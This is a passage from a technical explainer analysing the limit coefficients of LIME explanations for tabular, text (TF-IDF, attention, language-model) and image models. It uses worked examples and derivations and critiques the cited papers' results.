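For a linear model $f(x)=a_0+\sum_ja_jx_j$, the other columns contribute the same amount to both means and cancel. Let $\mu_{jb}$ be the average of the values LIME draws from bin $b$ of column $j$, and let $b^*$ be the bin of $\xi$. Then

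$$\beta_j=a_j\left(\mu_{jb^*}-\frac1{p-1}\sum_{b\neq b^*}\mu_{jb}\right).$$

This is Corollary 4 of *Looking Deeper*. The coefficient is the model's slope times a gap that depends only on the training data and on which bin $\xi$ falls in. In the simplified variant that Garreau and von Luxburg analysed earlier, the coefficient was also proportional to the slope, but the factor there depended on the bandwidth.

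Suppose a column's training values are uniform on $[-10,10]$. The quartiles are then $-5$, 0 and 5, and by symmetry the mean of the draws from each bin is the bin's midpoint.

| Bin of $\xi_j$ | Mean of that bin | Mean of the other three | Multiplier of $a_j$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 to −5 | −7.5 | 2.5 | −10 |
| −5 to 0 | −2.5 | 0.83 | −3.33 |
| 0 to 5 | 2.5 | −0.83 | 3.33 |
| 5 to 10 | 7.5 | −2.5 | 10 |

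The coefficient takes four different values, even though the model's slope is the same everywhere. It changes sign when $\xi_j$ moves from −0.1 to 0.1 and triples when $\xi_j$ moves from 4.9 to 5.1. With an odd number of bins, the middle bin of a symmetric column would have a multiplier of zero.

If the output rises with a column, a negative coefficient means that the value of $\xi$ in that column lies in a bin whose average is lower than that of the others. It does not mean that the output falls when the column increases. For example, a low income gets a negative coefficient because it lowers the score, even though a higher income would raise it. Sokol and Flach similarly describe the coefficient as the importance of the value being within a specified range.

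Because the comparison is with the mean, the results can be surprising when a column is skewed. Suppose the incomes LIME draws from the lender's four bins average 18, 35, 56 and 130. An applicant with an income of 52 earns more than the median of 45 and falls in the third bin. The other three bins average 61, so the multiplier is $56-61=-5$. LIME would give this applicant a negative income coefficient even if the model's output rises steadily with income, because a few very high earners pull up the average of the top bin.

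The gap also affects rankings. If two columns have the uniform distribution in the table, a slope of 2 produces a coefficient of 6.67 when $\xi$ lies between 0 and 5, while a slope of 1 produces a coefficient of 10 when $\xi$ lies between 5 and 10. LIME then ranks the column with the smaller slope first. That ranking may make sense to someone who wants to know which column contributes most to this prediction, relative to a typical row, but it would mislead someone who wants to know which column to change.

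Users who want slopes can switch off LIME's binning. Patel (2026) did so in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, a study of how binning an age column affects explanations of a random forest. By default, LIME would have binned age even in the condition meant to have no bins. Patel points out that without binning, a coefficient is a local slope per standard deviation of the training data. Theorem 1 does not apply when binning is off.

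### Additive models and unused columns

The cancellation that makes the linear case simple works for any *additive* model, which is a sum of separate functions of the columns, $f(x)=\sum_jf_j(x_j)$. Proposition 3 of *Looking Deeper* covers this case. The functions of the other columns have the same average whether or not column $j$ keeps its bin, so the coefficient depends on $f_j$ alone:

$$\beta_j=\big(\text{mean of }f_j\text{ in the bin of }\xi\big)-\big(\text{average of its means in the other bins}\big).$$

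LIME therefore explains such a model column by column, again at every bandwidth. The function of income, however complicated, does not affect the age coefficient.

LIME's coefficient can fail to show whether a function is rising or falling at the input. For example, if $f_j(x_j)=x_j^2$ on the uniform column from $-10$ to 10, the mean of $f_j$ is 50 higher in the two outer bins than in the two inner ones. For an input in an outer bin, one of the other three bins is high and two are low, so the coefficient is $\frac23\cdot50\approx33.3$. For an input in an inner bin, it is about $-33.3$. LIME therefore gives the same coefficient at $\xi_j=7$ and $\xi_j=-7$, although the slope is 14 at the first point and $-14$ at the second. The coefficient reflects only that both values are unusually far from zero, where the function is high.

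Proposition 9 of *Looking Deeper* states that $\beta_j=0$ for every bounded model $f$ that does not use column $j$. Moving that column to another bin does not change the model's output, and the remaining columns have the same distribution in both means, so the two means are equal. Additivity gives the same result in the special case where the rest of the model is a sum. In an actual run, the coefficient fluctuates around zero.

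Tabular LIME gives a coefficient of zero to a column that the model ignores, even if that column is strongly correlated with one the model uses. For example, age and income may rise together in the training data, but LIME samples them independently, so the age coefficient is zero if the model uses only income.

The guarantee concerns the columns that enter the model's calculation. If a lender's model does not take an applicant's ethnicity as an input but uses a postcode that reveals it, LIME would give the postcode a coefficient. The converse of the guarantee does not hold, because a column that the model uses may also get a coefficient of zero, as with the middle bin above.

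### One explanation for a whole cell

The bins divide the input space into $p^d$ rectangular cells. In the theorem, the limit coefficients and the intercept depend on $\xi$ only through its cell. This is because, for any two inputs in the same cell, LIME draws the same samples, assigns them the same zeros and ones, and gives them the same weights.

In the earlier example of the lender's tree, a second applicant, aged 33 and also earning 52, falls into the same cell as the first. The tree returns 0.8 for the first applicant and 0.5 for the second, but LIME gives both the coefficients −0.02 for age and 0.23 for income, and its surrogate model predicts 0.57 for both. The tree's outputs differ only because it splits on age at 35, and neither explanation shows that split.

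*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) treats this as a failure of *consistency*, the requirement that inputs with the same explanation get the same prediction. LIME does not meet this requirement in general, because inputs with the same interpretable features share a surrogate even when the model returns different outputs for them. Drawing more samples cannot remove the mismatch, because the coefficients converge to limits that are the same for every input in the cell.

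The size of the mismatch depends on how much the model varies within a cell. For an additive model, the surrogate's prediction at $\xi$ is the average output over the cell. If $f(x)=x$ on the uniform column, the surrogate predicts 2.5 for every input between 0 and 5, so it is wrong by almost 2.5 near an edge of the bin. With ten such columns and an input near a corner of its cell, these errors can add up to almost 25. When the columns interact, as in the lender's tree, the prediction also depends on the model's output outside the cell, so it may differ from the average over the cell (0.56 in that example).

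Sokol and Flach add that turning every bin except the one containing $\xi$ into a 0 wastes some of the effort of choosing the bins. Even if the cuts separate a model's low, middle and high regions very well, the surrogate still averages over everything outside the bin of $\xi$.

### Products of columns and decision trees

When columns interact, the coefficient of one depends on the others. The simplest such model is a product, $f(x)=\prod_kf_k(x_k)$. Let $A_k$ be the mean of $f_k$ over the bin of $\xi$ and $B_k$ the average of its means over the other bins. After weighting, the columns are independent, so the mean of a product is the product of the means, and

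$$\beta_j=(A_j-B_j)\prod_{k\neq j}\big(qA_k+(1-q)B_k\big).$$

This is equivalent to Proposition 5 of *Looking Deeper*. The first factor is the coefficient column $j$ would get on its own. The remaining factors are the average values of the other functions over LIME's weighted samples, and they scale that coefficient. The result now also depends on the bandwidth, through $q$.

An input reaches a leaf of a decision tree if its value in each column tested on the path lies in a certain interval. Products matter because the function that equals 1 on the leaf and 0 elsewhere is a product of one yes-or-no function per column. For such a function, $A_k$ is the share of draws from the bin of $\xi$ that fall in the leaf's interval, and $B_k$ is the corresponding share for the other bins. A column that the path never tests has $A_k=B_k=1$, so its coefficient is zero and it doesn't affect the other coefficients.

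Proposition 6 of the paper covers a single leaf, and Corollary 7 sums the leaves' coefficients, each multiplied by the leaf's output. For the leaf of the lender's tree with output 0.8, the shares are $A=0.5$ and $B=0.667$ for age, and $A=0.8$ and $B=0.333$ for income. Its age coefficient is $(0.5-0.667)(0.342\cdot0.8+0.658\cdot0.333)=-0.082$, which contributes $0.8\cdot(-0.082)$ to the total. The leaf with output 0.5 has an age coefficient of $+0.082$, because it covers exactly the ages that the first leaf excludes. The leaf for low incomes does not test age, so it contributes nothing. The total is $0.3\cdot(-0.082)=-0.02$, as before.

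*Looking Deeper* also checked the formula on a tree grown with CART, a standard algorithm for building decision trees, and found that LIME's output matched the formula. This confirms the calculation, but LIME's explanation can still misdescribe the tree, as in the lender's example, where the formula reproduces the wrong sign.

A tree whose splits coincide with bin edges avoids that problem, because each share within a bin is then 0 or 1. But quartiles come from the training data alone, so there is no reason for them to match a model's splits. Sokol and Flach recommend choosing the cells according to the model's predictions instead, for example by fitting a decision tree to those predictions. They compared such cells with quartile cells on four public data sets, using the true labels in place of a model's predictions, and measured how uniform the labels were within each cell. On the Boston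 house prices, a tree needed 80 leaves to produce more uniform cells than the quartile grid, where the data occupied 441 cells. On a diabetes data set, a tree needed 224 leaves, compared with 428 occupied grid cells. A tree's cells do not form a grid, so Theorem 1 would not apply to them without changes.

### Bumps that are far from the input

Interactions are also a problem because a sample's weight depends only on how many of its columns fall outside the bins of $\xi$, not on how far outside they fall. The model's behavior far from $\xi$ can therefore influence the explanation as much as its behavior nearby.

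Consider two columns, both uniform on $[-10,10]$ with four bins, and a model that returns 1 if both values are above 5 and 0 otherwise. The model has a plateau in one corner cell and is completely flat outside it. The product formula gives three kinds of explanation at the default bandwidth:

| Position of $\xi$ | Example | $\beta_1$ | $\beta_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the plateau | $(7,7)$ | 0.34 | 0.34 |
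| Level with the plateau in column 2 only | $(-7,7)$ | −0.11 | 0.22 |
| Level with it in neither column | $(-7,-7)$ | −0.07 | −0.07 |

The point $(-7,7)$ is 12 units from the plateau. No small change to either value would affect the model's output, yet LIME gives the second column a coefficient of 0.22, almost two thirds of its coefficient on the plateau. LIME gives the same explanation at $(4,7)$, which is one unit from the plateau.

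The difference of means is positive because samples that keep the second column above 5 sometimes also have a first value above 5, which puts them on the plateau, while samples whose second value drops below 5 never land there. A high second value is therefore associated with a higher output across LIME's samples, even though it has no effect as long as the first value stays near $-7$. The value 0.22 is correct as an average over the whole grid, but it does not describe how the model behaves around $(-7,7)$.

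*Looking Deeper* demonstrated the effect with a bump function, which is high in one region and flat elsewhere. LIME returned large coefficients for inputs in the flat region that were aligned with the bump along one axis. A user who saw only the explanation would conclude that the model is sensitive to that column at those inputs.

The effect does not depend on sharp edges. A *Gaussian kernel*, $f(x)=\exp(-\|x-\zeta\|^2/(2\gamma^2))$, is a smooth bump with its peak at $\zeta$ and a width set by $\gamma$. It too is a product over columns, so the same formula applies once the mean of each factor over a bin is known. Let a bin run from $l$ to $r$, and let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of the Gaussian that LIME truncates to it. Multiplying the two bell curves and integrating over the bin gives

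$$\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\gamma^2}}\;e^{-\frac{(\mu-\zeta_k)^2}{2(\sigma^2+\gamma^2)}}\;\frac{\Phi\big(\frac{r-m}{s}\big)-\Phi\big(\frac{l-m}{s}\big)}{\Phi\big(\frac{r-\mu}{\sigma}\big)-\Phi\big(\frac{l-\mu}{\sigma}\big)},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, $m=(\gamma^2\mu+\sigma^2\zeta_k)/(\gamma^2+\sigma^2)$ and $s=\sigma\gamma/\sqrt{\sigma^2+\gamma^2}$. Proposition 8 of the paper deals with this case. It extends to kernel methods such as kernel ridge regression, whose predictions are weighted sums of bumps centred on training points.

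With the peak at $(7.5,7.5)$, $\gamma=2$ and the same two uniform columns, the mean of one factor is 0.86 in the peak's own bin, 0.08 in the next one and practically zero in the other two. At the peak, both coefficients are 0.26. At $(-7.5,7.5)$, the kernel's value is less than a trillionth and its slope in the second column is exactly zero, but LIME still gives that column a coefficient of 0.17 and the first column −0.10.

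According to the paper, such alignments are rarer in high dimension. For a bump that is narrow in every column, this is true of the alignments that matter most, where a cell shares all but one of its bins with the plateau. Suppose the plateau occupies a single cell. With two columns, 6 of the 16 cells share exactly one bin with it. With ten columns, only about 3 cells in 100,000 share nine of the ten bins. But with ten columns LIME barely detects the plateau. Even for an input on it, each coefficient is only about 0.000007, because hardly any sample keeps the other nine bins.

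The remark is less reassuring for a model that uses an interaction between two of ten available columns, as a shallow tree might. The eight unused columns drop out of the product formula, so the share of inputs that match the plateau in exactly one relevant column is still 6 in 16. The default bandwidth also grows with the number of columns, which brings the artifact closer in size to the real signal. In the ten-column table, the second column's coefficient is 0.27 on the plateau and 0.24 at an input that matches the plateau only in that column.

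## What does LIME compute on text?

If a model only checks whether one particular word is present, LIME gives that word a limit coefficient of 1 and every other word 0, at any bandwidth and for any document with at least two distinct words. LIME therefore passes the simple test that Mardaoui and Garreau used to motivate their analysis. The coefficients are more complicated for a model that combines words or uses TF-IDF values, because they then depend on how often words survive LIME's deletions together.

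### How often words survive together

The numbers $\alpha_m=\mathbb E[\pi z_1\cdots z_m]$ measure this joint survival. With a very large bandwidth every sample has weight 1, and $\alpha_m$ is the probability that $m$ given words all survive. LIME draws the number of deletions uniformly from 1 to $d$, and Mardaoui and Garreau obtain

$$\alpha_m\to\frac{d-m}{(m+1)\,d}\approx\frac1{m+1}\quad\text{for a long document.}$$

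The approximation holds because, in a long document, the share $t$ of deleted words is nearly uniform between 0 and 1. For a fixed $t$, the probability that $m$ given words all remain is about $(1-t)^m$, which averages to $1/(m+1)$ over $t$. Two given words therefore both remain in about a third of the samples, compared with a quarter if an independent coin flip decided whether to delete each word.

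The default bandwidth lowers these values, mostly for small $m$, because it gives little weight to samples with many words removed. For a long document, these values are as follows.

| $m$ | $\alpha_m$, very large bandwidth | $\alpha_m$, default bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

With a very large bandwidth and many words, the multipliers in the formula that text and images share become $\sigma_2/c_d\approx6$ and $\sigma_1/c_d\approx\sigma_3/c_d\approx-6/d$. Each word is present in about half the samples, so $\mathbb E[z_jf]$ is half the model's mean output over the samples that contain word $j$. This gives

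$$\beta_j\approx3\left(\mathbb E[f\mid w_j\text{ present}]-\frac1d\sum_{k}\mathbb E[f\mid w_k\text{ present}]\right).$$

LIME gives a word a high coefficient if the model's mean output when that word is present is higher than its mean output when a typical word of the document is present.

For tables, LIME compares samples that keep a feature with samples that lose it. On text, that comparison would give weight to irrelevant words. Suppose the model returns 1 if "food" is present and 0 otherwise, and consider the unrelated word "table". Among samples that contain "table", two thirds also contain "food", since both words tend to remain when LIME deletes few words. Among samples without "table", only one third contain "food". The difference between these means would give "table" a coefficient of 1/3. The text formula instead compares the mean for samples that contain "table" with the corresponding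 mean for other words. Both are 2/3, so "table" gets zero, while "food" gets $3(1-\frac23)=1$.

This reading is safe only for large bandwidths: in one example, the coefficient of the word "came" even changes sign as the bandwidth grows.

### Models that need several words at once

Suppose the model returns 1 if $m$ given words are all present and 0 otherwise. Then $\mathbb E[\pi z_jf]$ is $\alpha_m$ if $j$ is one of the needed words, because requiring it a second time changes nothing. It is $\alpha_{m+1}$ for any other word. Proposition 3 of Mardaoui and Garreau inserts these values into the general formula. Subtracting the coefficient of an unneeded word from that of a needed one leaves

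$$\beta_{\text{needed}}-\beta_{\text{other}}=\frac{\alpha_m-\alpha_{m+1}}{\alpha_1-\alpha_2}.$$

For a very large bandwidth, $\alpha_m-\alpha_{m+1}=\frac{d+1}{d\,(m+1)(m+2)}$. The length of the document cancels in the ratio, and the difference is exactly $\frac{6}{(m+1)(m+2)}$. The other words have the coefficient

$$\beta_{\text{other}}=-\frac{6\,m(m-1)}{(m+1)(m+2)\,d(d-1)},$$

which is tiny in a long document. Each needed word therefore gets about 1, 0.5 or 0.3 when the model needs one, two or three words. At the default bandwidth, the values for a long document are 1, 0.63 and 0.43.

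The other words get a small but nonzero coefficient once $m$ is at least 2. Tabular LIME provably gives zero to a column that the model ignores. Mardaoui and Garreau remark that they could not prove the same for text, and the formula shows that it is false. With two needed words, an ignored word gets −1/6 in a three-word text but only −0.0008 in a 35-word review, which no user would notice.

Long conjunctions are a bigger problem in practice. If the model returns 1 only when ten particular words are all present, each word gets a coefficient of just 0.045, and the surrogate predicts about 0.32 for the original document, where the model returns 1. Few samples keep all ten words, so the model rarely returns 1 on LIME's samples.

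### A small decision tree

Mardaoui and Garreau apply the result to a tree that returns 1 if a review contains "food", or else if it contains both "about" and "everything". With $z_1,z_2,z_3$ for the three words, the tree is

$$z_1+(1-z_1)z_2z_3=z_1+z_2z_3-z_1z_2z_3 .$$

Each term is a conjunction, so the coefficients follow from linearity. The coefficient of "food" is $1-0.3=0.7$, with 1 from the first term and $-0.3$ from the last. The coefficients of "about" and "everything" are each $0.5-0.3=0.2$.

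For a Yelp review with 35 distinct words and the default bandwidth, the exact formula gives coefficients of about 0.56, 0.20 and 0.20. The value for "food" is somewhat lower than in the large-bandwidth approximation. In 100 runs of LIME on this review, each with 5,000 samples, the coefficients scattered around the exact predictions, and those for words outside the tree were near zero. On a 29-word review, the order of the coefficients was the same at bandwidths of 0.05 and 0.35.

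Deleting one word at a time would reveal nothing about this tree. If the review contains all three words, deleting any one of them leaves the output at 1, because either "food" or the other two words together are enough. LIME finds the three words because it also deletes them in combination.

In this tree, words near the root get more weight, as Mardaoui and Garreau observe, but their position is not the cause. LIME uses only the tree's outputs, so a tree with "about" at the root that returned the same output as this one for every document would get the same coefficients. "Food" gets a larger coefficient because it can turn the output on by itself.

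A second experiment adds two terms to the rule, one for "bad" and one for "bad" together with "character". At a large bandwidth, the same arithmetic gives "bad" about $1+0.5=1.5$ and "character" 0.5. The runs at the default bandwidth again agreed with the theory.

This calculation does not cover two kinds of tree behavior. LIME only deletes words, so if a tree outputs 1 because the review does *not* contain "refund", no coefficient can show it. The proposition also covers only splits on whether a word is present, but a tree trained on TF-IDF values may split at a positive value. A word's TF-IDF value can then cross that threshold when LIME deletes other words.

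### Linear models on TF-IDF values

Let $\phi(x)_j$ be the rescaled TF-IDF value of word $j$ in document $x$. A linear model is $f(x)=\sum_ja_j\phi(x)_j$.

Because of the rescaling, the squares $\omega_k=\phi(\xi)_k^2$ add up to 1, so $\omega_k$ is word $k$'s share of the squared length. If LIME deletes a set of words $S$ with total share $H_S$, each surviving word has the new value

$$\phi(x)_j=\frac{\phi(\xi)_j}{\sqrt{1-H_S}} .$$

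By linearity, it is enough to start with a model that returns the value of one word, $f(x)=\phi(x)_j$. Let $E_j$ be the mean of $1/\sqrt{1-H_S}$ over samples that keep word $j$, and $E_{jk}$ the mean over samples that keep both $j$ and some other word $k$. These two groups make up about a half and a third of all samples. With a very large bandwidth, the multipliers 6 and $-6/d$ then give

$$\beta_j\approx6\Big(\tfrac12E_j-\tfrac13E_{jk}\Big)\phi(\xi)_j=(3E_j-2E_{jk})\,\phi(\xi)_j .$$

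On average, $H_S$ is about 1/3 in samples that kept word $j$, and about 1/4 in samples that kept two given words. Mardaoui and Garreau then take a shortcut and put the average of $H_S$ inside the square root, instead of averaging the whole expression:

$$E_j\approx\frac1{\sqrt{1-1/3}}\approx1.22,\qquad E_{jk}\approx\frac1{\sqrt{1-1/4}}\approx1.15,\qquad 3E_j-2E_{jk}\approx1.36 .$$

For any word other than $j$, the terms nearly cancel. Summing over all words gives the paper's result for the full linear model, $\beta_j\approx1.36\,a_j\,\phi(\xi)_j$. A word scores high if its coefficient in the model is large and it is prominent in the document, which is what one would want from an explanation.

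The derivation assumes a very large bandwidth, many words and no word with a dominant share of the squared length. The authors tested the result at the default bandwidth on a review with 29 distinct words, with random Gaussian model coefficients and 100 runs. The match was very good, which surprised them given the bandwidth assumption. A review with 52 words gave similar accuracy.

This is partly because two errors nearly cancel. The shortcut always underestimates the averages, as the authors note. Computing them exactly for many small words gives $E_j=4/3$ and $E_{jk}=6/5$, and hence a factor of 1.6 in the limit for which 1.36 was derived. But the default bandwidth gives more weight to samples with few deletions, where the rescaling matters less, and the exact factor at that bandwidth is about 1.31, which is close to 1.36.

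Adding up the contributions, the last step, requires another condition. Each word's presence slightly shrinks the values of all the others. The effect on any one word is of order $1/d$, but the effects on all $d$ words can add up. Suppose all words have the same TF-IDF value and the same coefficient $a$. The model then returns $a$ times the square root of the number of remaining words, and LIME's coefficient at the default bandwidth is about $0.65\,a\,\phi(\xi)_j$, half of what the rule predicts. The test could not have detected this problem because it used random coefficients of both signs, for which these small effects largely cancel. The problem would appear in a review where nearly all words have coefficients of the same sign.

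A dominant word causes a larger distortion. If one word accounts for 90% of the squared length, deleting it multiplies every other value by about 3.2. Consider a model that uses only one of the minor words, in a long document and with a large bandwidth. LIME gives that word about 3.4 times its TF-IDF value. It gives the dominant word, whose coefficient in the model is zero, about −1.7 times the minor word's TF-IDF value. The dominant word does hold down the output, so this negative value is not wrong, but it would mislead a reader who expects the model's coefficients.

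### A one-layer attention classifier

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, extended the analysis to a small neural network for classifying movie reviews. It uses *attention*, the mechanism at the core of transformers, the networks behind today's language models. The network turns the token at each position $t$ (here, a word) into a *key* $k_t$ and a *value* $v_t$, both of which are vectors that depend on the word and its position. A fixed *query* vector $q$ determines how much each position counts:

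$$r_t=\frac{g_t}{\sum_sg_s},\qquad g_t=\exp\!\big(q^\top k_t/\sqrt{d_{\text{att}}}\big),$$

where $d_{\text{att}}$ is the length of the keys. The attention weights $r_t$ add up to 1. A final linear layer turns each value vector into a single score $u_t$, and the output is the weighted average $f(x)=\sum_tr_tu_t$. The review counts as positive if $f(x)>0$. The full model averages several such *heads*, and by linearity so does its explanation.

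The network always processes the same number of positions, $T_{\max}$, and fills unused ones with a placeholder for unknown words. LIME "deletes" a word by putting the placeholder in its position. Let $u_t^\circ$ be the placeholder's score at position $t$, and $r_t^\circ$ the attention weight it would have there if every position held a placeholder. For a word $j$ at position $t$, the theorem states that

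$$\beta_j\approx\tfrac32\big(r_tu_t-r_t^\circ u_t^\circ\big).$$

It assumes a large bandwidth, a document of distinct words that is long but much shorter than $T_{\max}$, and bounded scores and attention. The main difficulty in the proof is that $f$ is a ratio of two random sums. The denominator has so many terms that it varies little, so Lopardo and colleagues replace the mean of the ratio by the ratio of the means.

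The idea that LIME compares the product of a word's attention and score with the same product for the placeholder is sound, but the formula needs two corrections. One is that the factor 3/2 should be 1. The proof treats every number of deletions as equally likely even among samples that kept a given word, although these samples have typically lost fewer words. It therefore puts the probability that another word also survives at 1/2 instead of 2/3, so the large-bandwidth formula gives $3(1-\frac12)=\frac32$ instead of $3(1-\frac23)=1$.

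The other correction concerns the denominator. Suppose every word and the placeholder have the same score $u$. An average of equal numbers is $u$ however the attention is distributed, so the model is constant and all limit coefficients are zero. The theorem gives $\frac32u(r_t-r_t^\circ)$, which is generally not zero. The errors it neglects are small at each position but add up over all $T_{\max}$ of them, just as in the TF-IDF case. Under the theorem's own assumptions, expanding the ratio to first order gives

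$$\beta_j\approx r_t\big(u_t-f(\xi)\big)-r_t^\circ\big(u_t^\circ-f(\xi)\big).$$

A word with a score of zero pulls the average towards zero, so LIME can give it a substantial coefficient against the prediction. Lopardo and colleagues say instead that such a word loses its influence, however much attention it gets, and they count this as an advantage of LIME over raw attention weights.

The network was trained on the IMDB collection of movie reviews, with 256 positions. For a negative review with 99 tokens and 71 distinct words, five default runs of LIME gave coefficients close to the theorem's predictions. Over the whole test set, the Euclidean distance between LIME's coefficients and the predicted ones averaged 0.808. Spread evenly over 71 words, that would be about 0.1 per coefficient, which is small relative to the coefficients of the strongest words but large relative to most others.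 The agreement for strong words does not necessarily support the factor 3/2, because a trained network can concentrate its attention on a few words. Deleting some of them then raises the share of the rest, as with TF-IDF, which would push the coefficients above the first-order value.

The paper gives no comparable formula for deeper networks, but it does include an experiment on a classifier with six layers and six heads. On one review, the sizes of LIME's coefficients correlated at 0.67 with the average attention in the first layer. This shows some relationship but does not test the theorem. In slides on the same work, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2025) still listed more layers and skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, as future work.

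### Larger language models

In *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) asked whether a linear surrogate can fit a transformer exactly. Their proof considers a text that repeats one token. Attention weights add up to 1, so the weighted average that attention computes is the same for one copy as for ten, while an additive model would add the token's weight for each copy. Apart from trivial cases, a transformer therefore cannot be additive over all texts, however many layers it has. The proof leaves out word positions, but they also found the mismatch in experiments with BERT and GPT-2, two standard transformers that use positions.

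LIME requires a weaker condition than the one the theorem rules out, because its surrogate only has to fit the deletions from one document. If most positions hold placeholders, as in the attention classifier's theorem, the model is close to additive on those deletions. Leemann and colleagues propose a surrogate with two numbers per token, a value and an importance that sets the value's weight in an average. This surrogate has the same form as the one-layer classifier without positions. When they removed up to ten tokens, it predicted the models' outputs with up to 70% less error than the closest competitor. On another test, which deletes tokens in order of their scores, LIME did almost as well as the new method on BERT (0.024 against 0.023, where lower is better) but much worse on GPT-2 (0.230 against 0.050).

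For models that write text, one must first choose a number to explain. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses the log-odds that the model would produce its original answer again after losing parts of the source material. Its features are sentences, and all samples have the same weight. It keeps or removes each sentence with equal probability, as LIME does with the features of an image but not of a text, so the $\alpha$ values above do not apply. Without the penalty that the method adds to keep most coefficients at zero, a sentence's limit coefficient would be the mean log-odds with the sentence minus the mean without it. The penalty lets the method work with few samples. In one example, 32 were enough for a source text of 98 sentences.

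Several methods from 2026 change the perturbations. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) also moves LIME to whole sentences, on the grounds that deleting single tokens corrupts the syntax and makes the results noisy. *LIME-LLM* (2026) uses a language model to fill the gaps with fluent text, so a zero in $z$ no longer stands for one fixed change to the input. Picov and Goru (2026), in *RoPE-LIME*, keep a closed model's answer fixed and use a smaller open model to compute that answer's probability after each perturbation. This reduces the number of calls to the closed model, but the coefficients then describe the smaller model and explain the closed one only to the extent that the two respond alike.

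## What does LIME compute on images?

When the bandwidth is large, LIME's limit coefficient for a superpixel is the model's mean output over samples that keep the superpixel, minus its mean output over samples that replace it. This simple interpretation is safe for images, unlike for text, because LIME decides independently whether to replace each superpixel. The coefficient measures the effect of swapping the original pixels for the replacement pixels, so it depends on both.

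### On minus off

With a very large bandwidth, $\alpha_m$ is $1/2^m$, the probability that $m$ given coins all come up "keep". The sum formula for images gives the values at the default bandwidth:

| $m$ | $\alpha_m$, very large bandwidth | default, 65 superpixels | default, 8 superpixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

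With 65 superpixels, the default values are close to half the large-bandwidth ones, because nearly every sample loses about half of its superpixels and so has a weight of about 0.50. Multiplying every weight by the same factor does not change a regression's coefficients. For the simple models below, the default bandwidth therefore gives nearly the same coefficients as a very large one when the image has many superpixels. With only eight, the share of superpixels that a sample loses varies more, so the weights affect the coefficients.

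For a very large bandwidth, the formula that text and images share reduces, as before, to $\beta_j=-2\,\mathbb E[f]+4\,\mathbb E[z_jf]$. A superpixel is on in half of the samples, so $\mathbb E[z_jf]=\frac12\mathbb E[f\mid z_j=1]$ and

$$\beta_j=2\big(\mathbb E[f\mid z_j=1]-\mathbb E[f]\big).$$

This is the form in which Garreau and Mardaoui state the result. The overall mean $\mathbb E[f]$ lies halfway between the "on" mean and the "off" mean, so twice the distance from it is the whole distance between the two:

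$$\beta_j=\mathbb E[f\mid z_j=1]-\mathbb E[f\mid z_j=0].$$

In the earlier dog picture, the network's mean output is 0.75 with the head and 0.15 without it. The difference is 0.6, which matches the value found there for equal weights. Game theorists call this difference the Banzhaf value.

Both means are taken over images in which LIME has replaced about half of the other superpixels. The coefficient therefore describes how much a superpixel matters in a half-erased picture, which may differ from how much it matters in the original. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024) object to this in *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations*. They divided a photograph of a hyena into 50, 100, 150 and 200 superpixels and each time explained a network's prediction, which had 99% confidence. As the number of superpixels increased, the range of the network's outputs narrowed, and the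 coefficients shrank and grew more alike.

To fix this, they draw the number of superpixels to keep uniformly, much as LIME does for words, then multiply each sample's weight by a factor that restores the original share of every count. This correction leaves all the expectations in $\Sigma$ and $\Gamma$ unchanged, so the limit coefficients are exactly those of ordinary LIME. The method can change the noise in a run of 1,000 samples, but it can't make the explanation more local.

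### Detecting a bright shape

The simplest image model that Garreau and Mardaoui study is a *shape detector* for grayscale images. It returns 1 if every pixel in a fixed set $\mathcal S$ is brighter than a threshold $\tau$, and 0 otherwise:

$$f(x)=\prod_{u\in\mathcal S}\mathbf 1_{x_u>\tau}.$$

Suppose the detector fires on $\xi$ and LIME replaces superpixels with black. A pixel of the shape then stays bright exactly when its superpixel is on. If the shape touches $m$ superpixels, numbered $1$ to $m$, the detector fires on a sample exactly when all $m$ are on, so $f(x)=z_1z_2\cdots z_m$.

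For $m=1$ the model is $z_1$, so the superpixel that contains the shape gets a coefficient of 1 and all others get 0, at any bandwidth. For larger $m$ and a large bandwidth, each coefficient is the difference between the model's mean output with that superpixel on and with it off. The detector fires with probability $1/2^{m-1}$ when superpixel 1 is on, since the other $m-1$ must be on too, and never fires when superpixel 1 is off. Each superpixel that the shape touches therefore gets $1/2^{m-1}$. A superpixel outside the shape gets 0, since switching it on or off has no effect on the output.

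When the shape spans two superpixels, their coefficients don't depend on how much of it each one contains. If 99 pixels of the shape lie in one superpixel and one lies in the next, both superpixels get 0.5. This matches the model's behavior, because blacking out either superpixel stops the detector. But it makes the explanation sensitive to where the segmentation algorithm draws its borders. If the border moves by one pixel, so that the first superpixel contains the whole shape, the coefficients change from 0.5 and 0.5 to 1 and 0.

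Garreau and Mardaoui describe the importance as "evenly divided" between the superpixels that the shape touches. It is even, but for more than two superpixels it is not a division of a fixed total:

| $m$ | Coefficient of each | Sum of coefficients | Surrogate's prediction for $\xi$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

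The last column is $(m+1)/2^m$, while the model returns 1 for $\xi$. If a shape covers ten superpixels, only about one sample in a thousand keeps all ten, and LIME draws a thousand samples by default. Text LIME does better, giving 0.045 to each of ten needed words.

A coefficient may also be small because any one of several superpixels is enough to produce the output. If a model returns 1 when *any* of $m$ superpixels is on, its output is always 1 with superpixel 1 on. With superpixel 1 off, the output is 0 only if the other $m-1$ are also off, so the mean is $1-1/2^{m-1}$. The difference is again $1/2^{m-1}$. At a large bandwidth, a model that returns 1 only when all five patches are on therefore gets the same five coefficients as a model that returns 1 when any of them is on. Only the intercepts differ, and users of image explanations don't normally see them.

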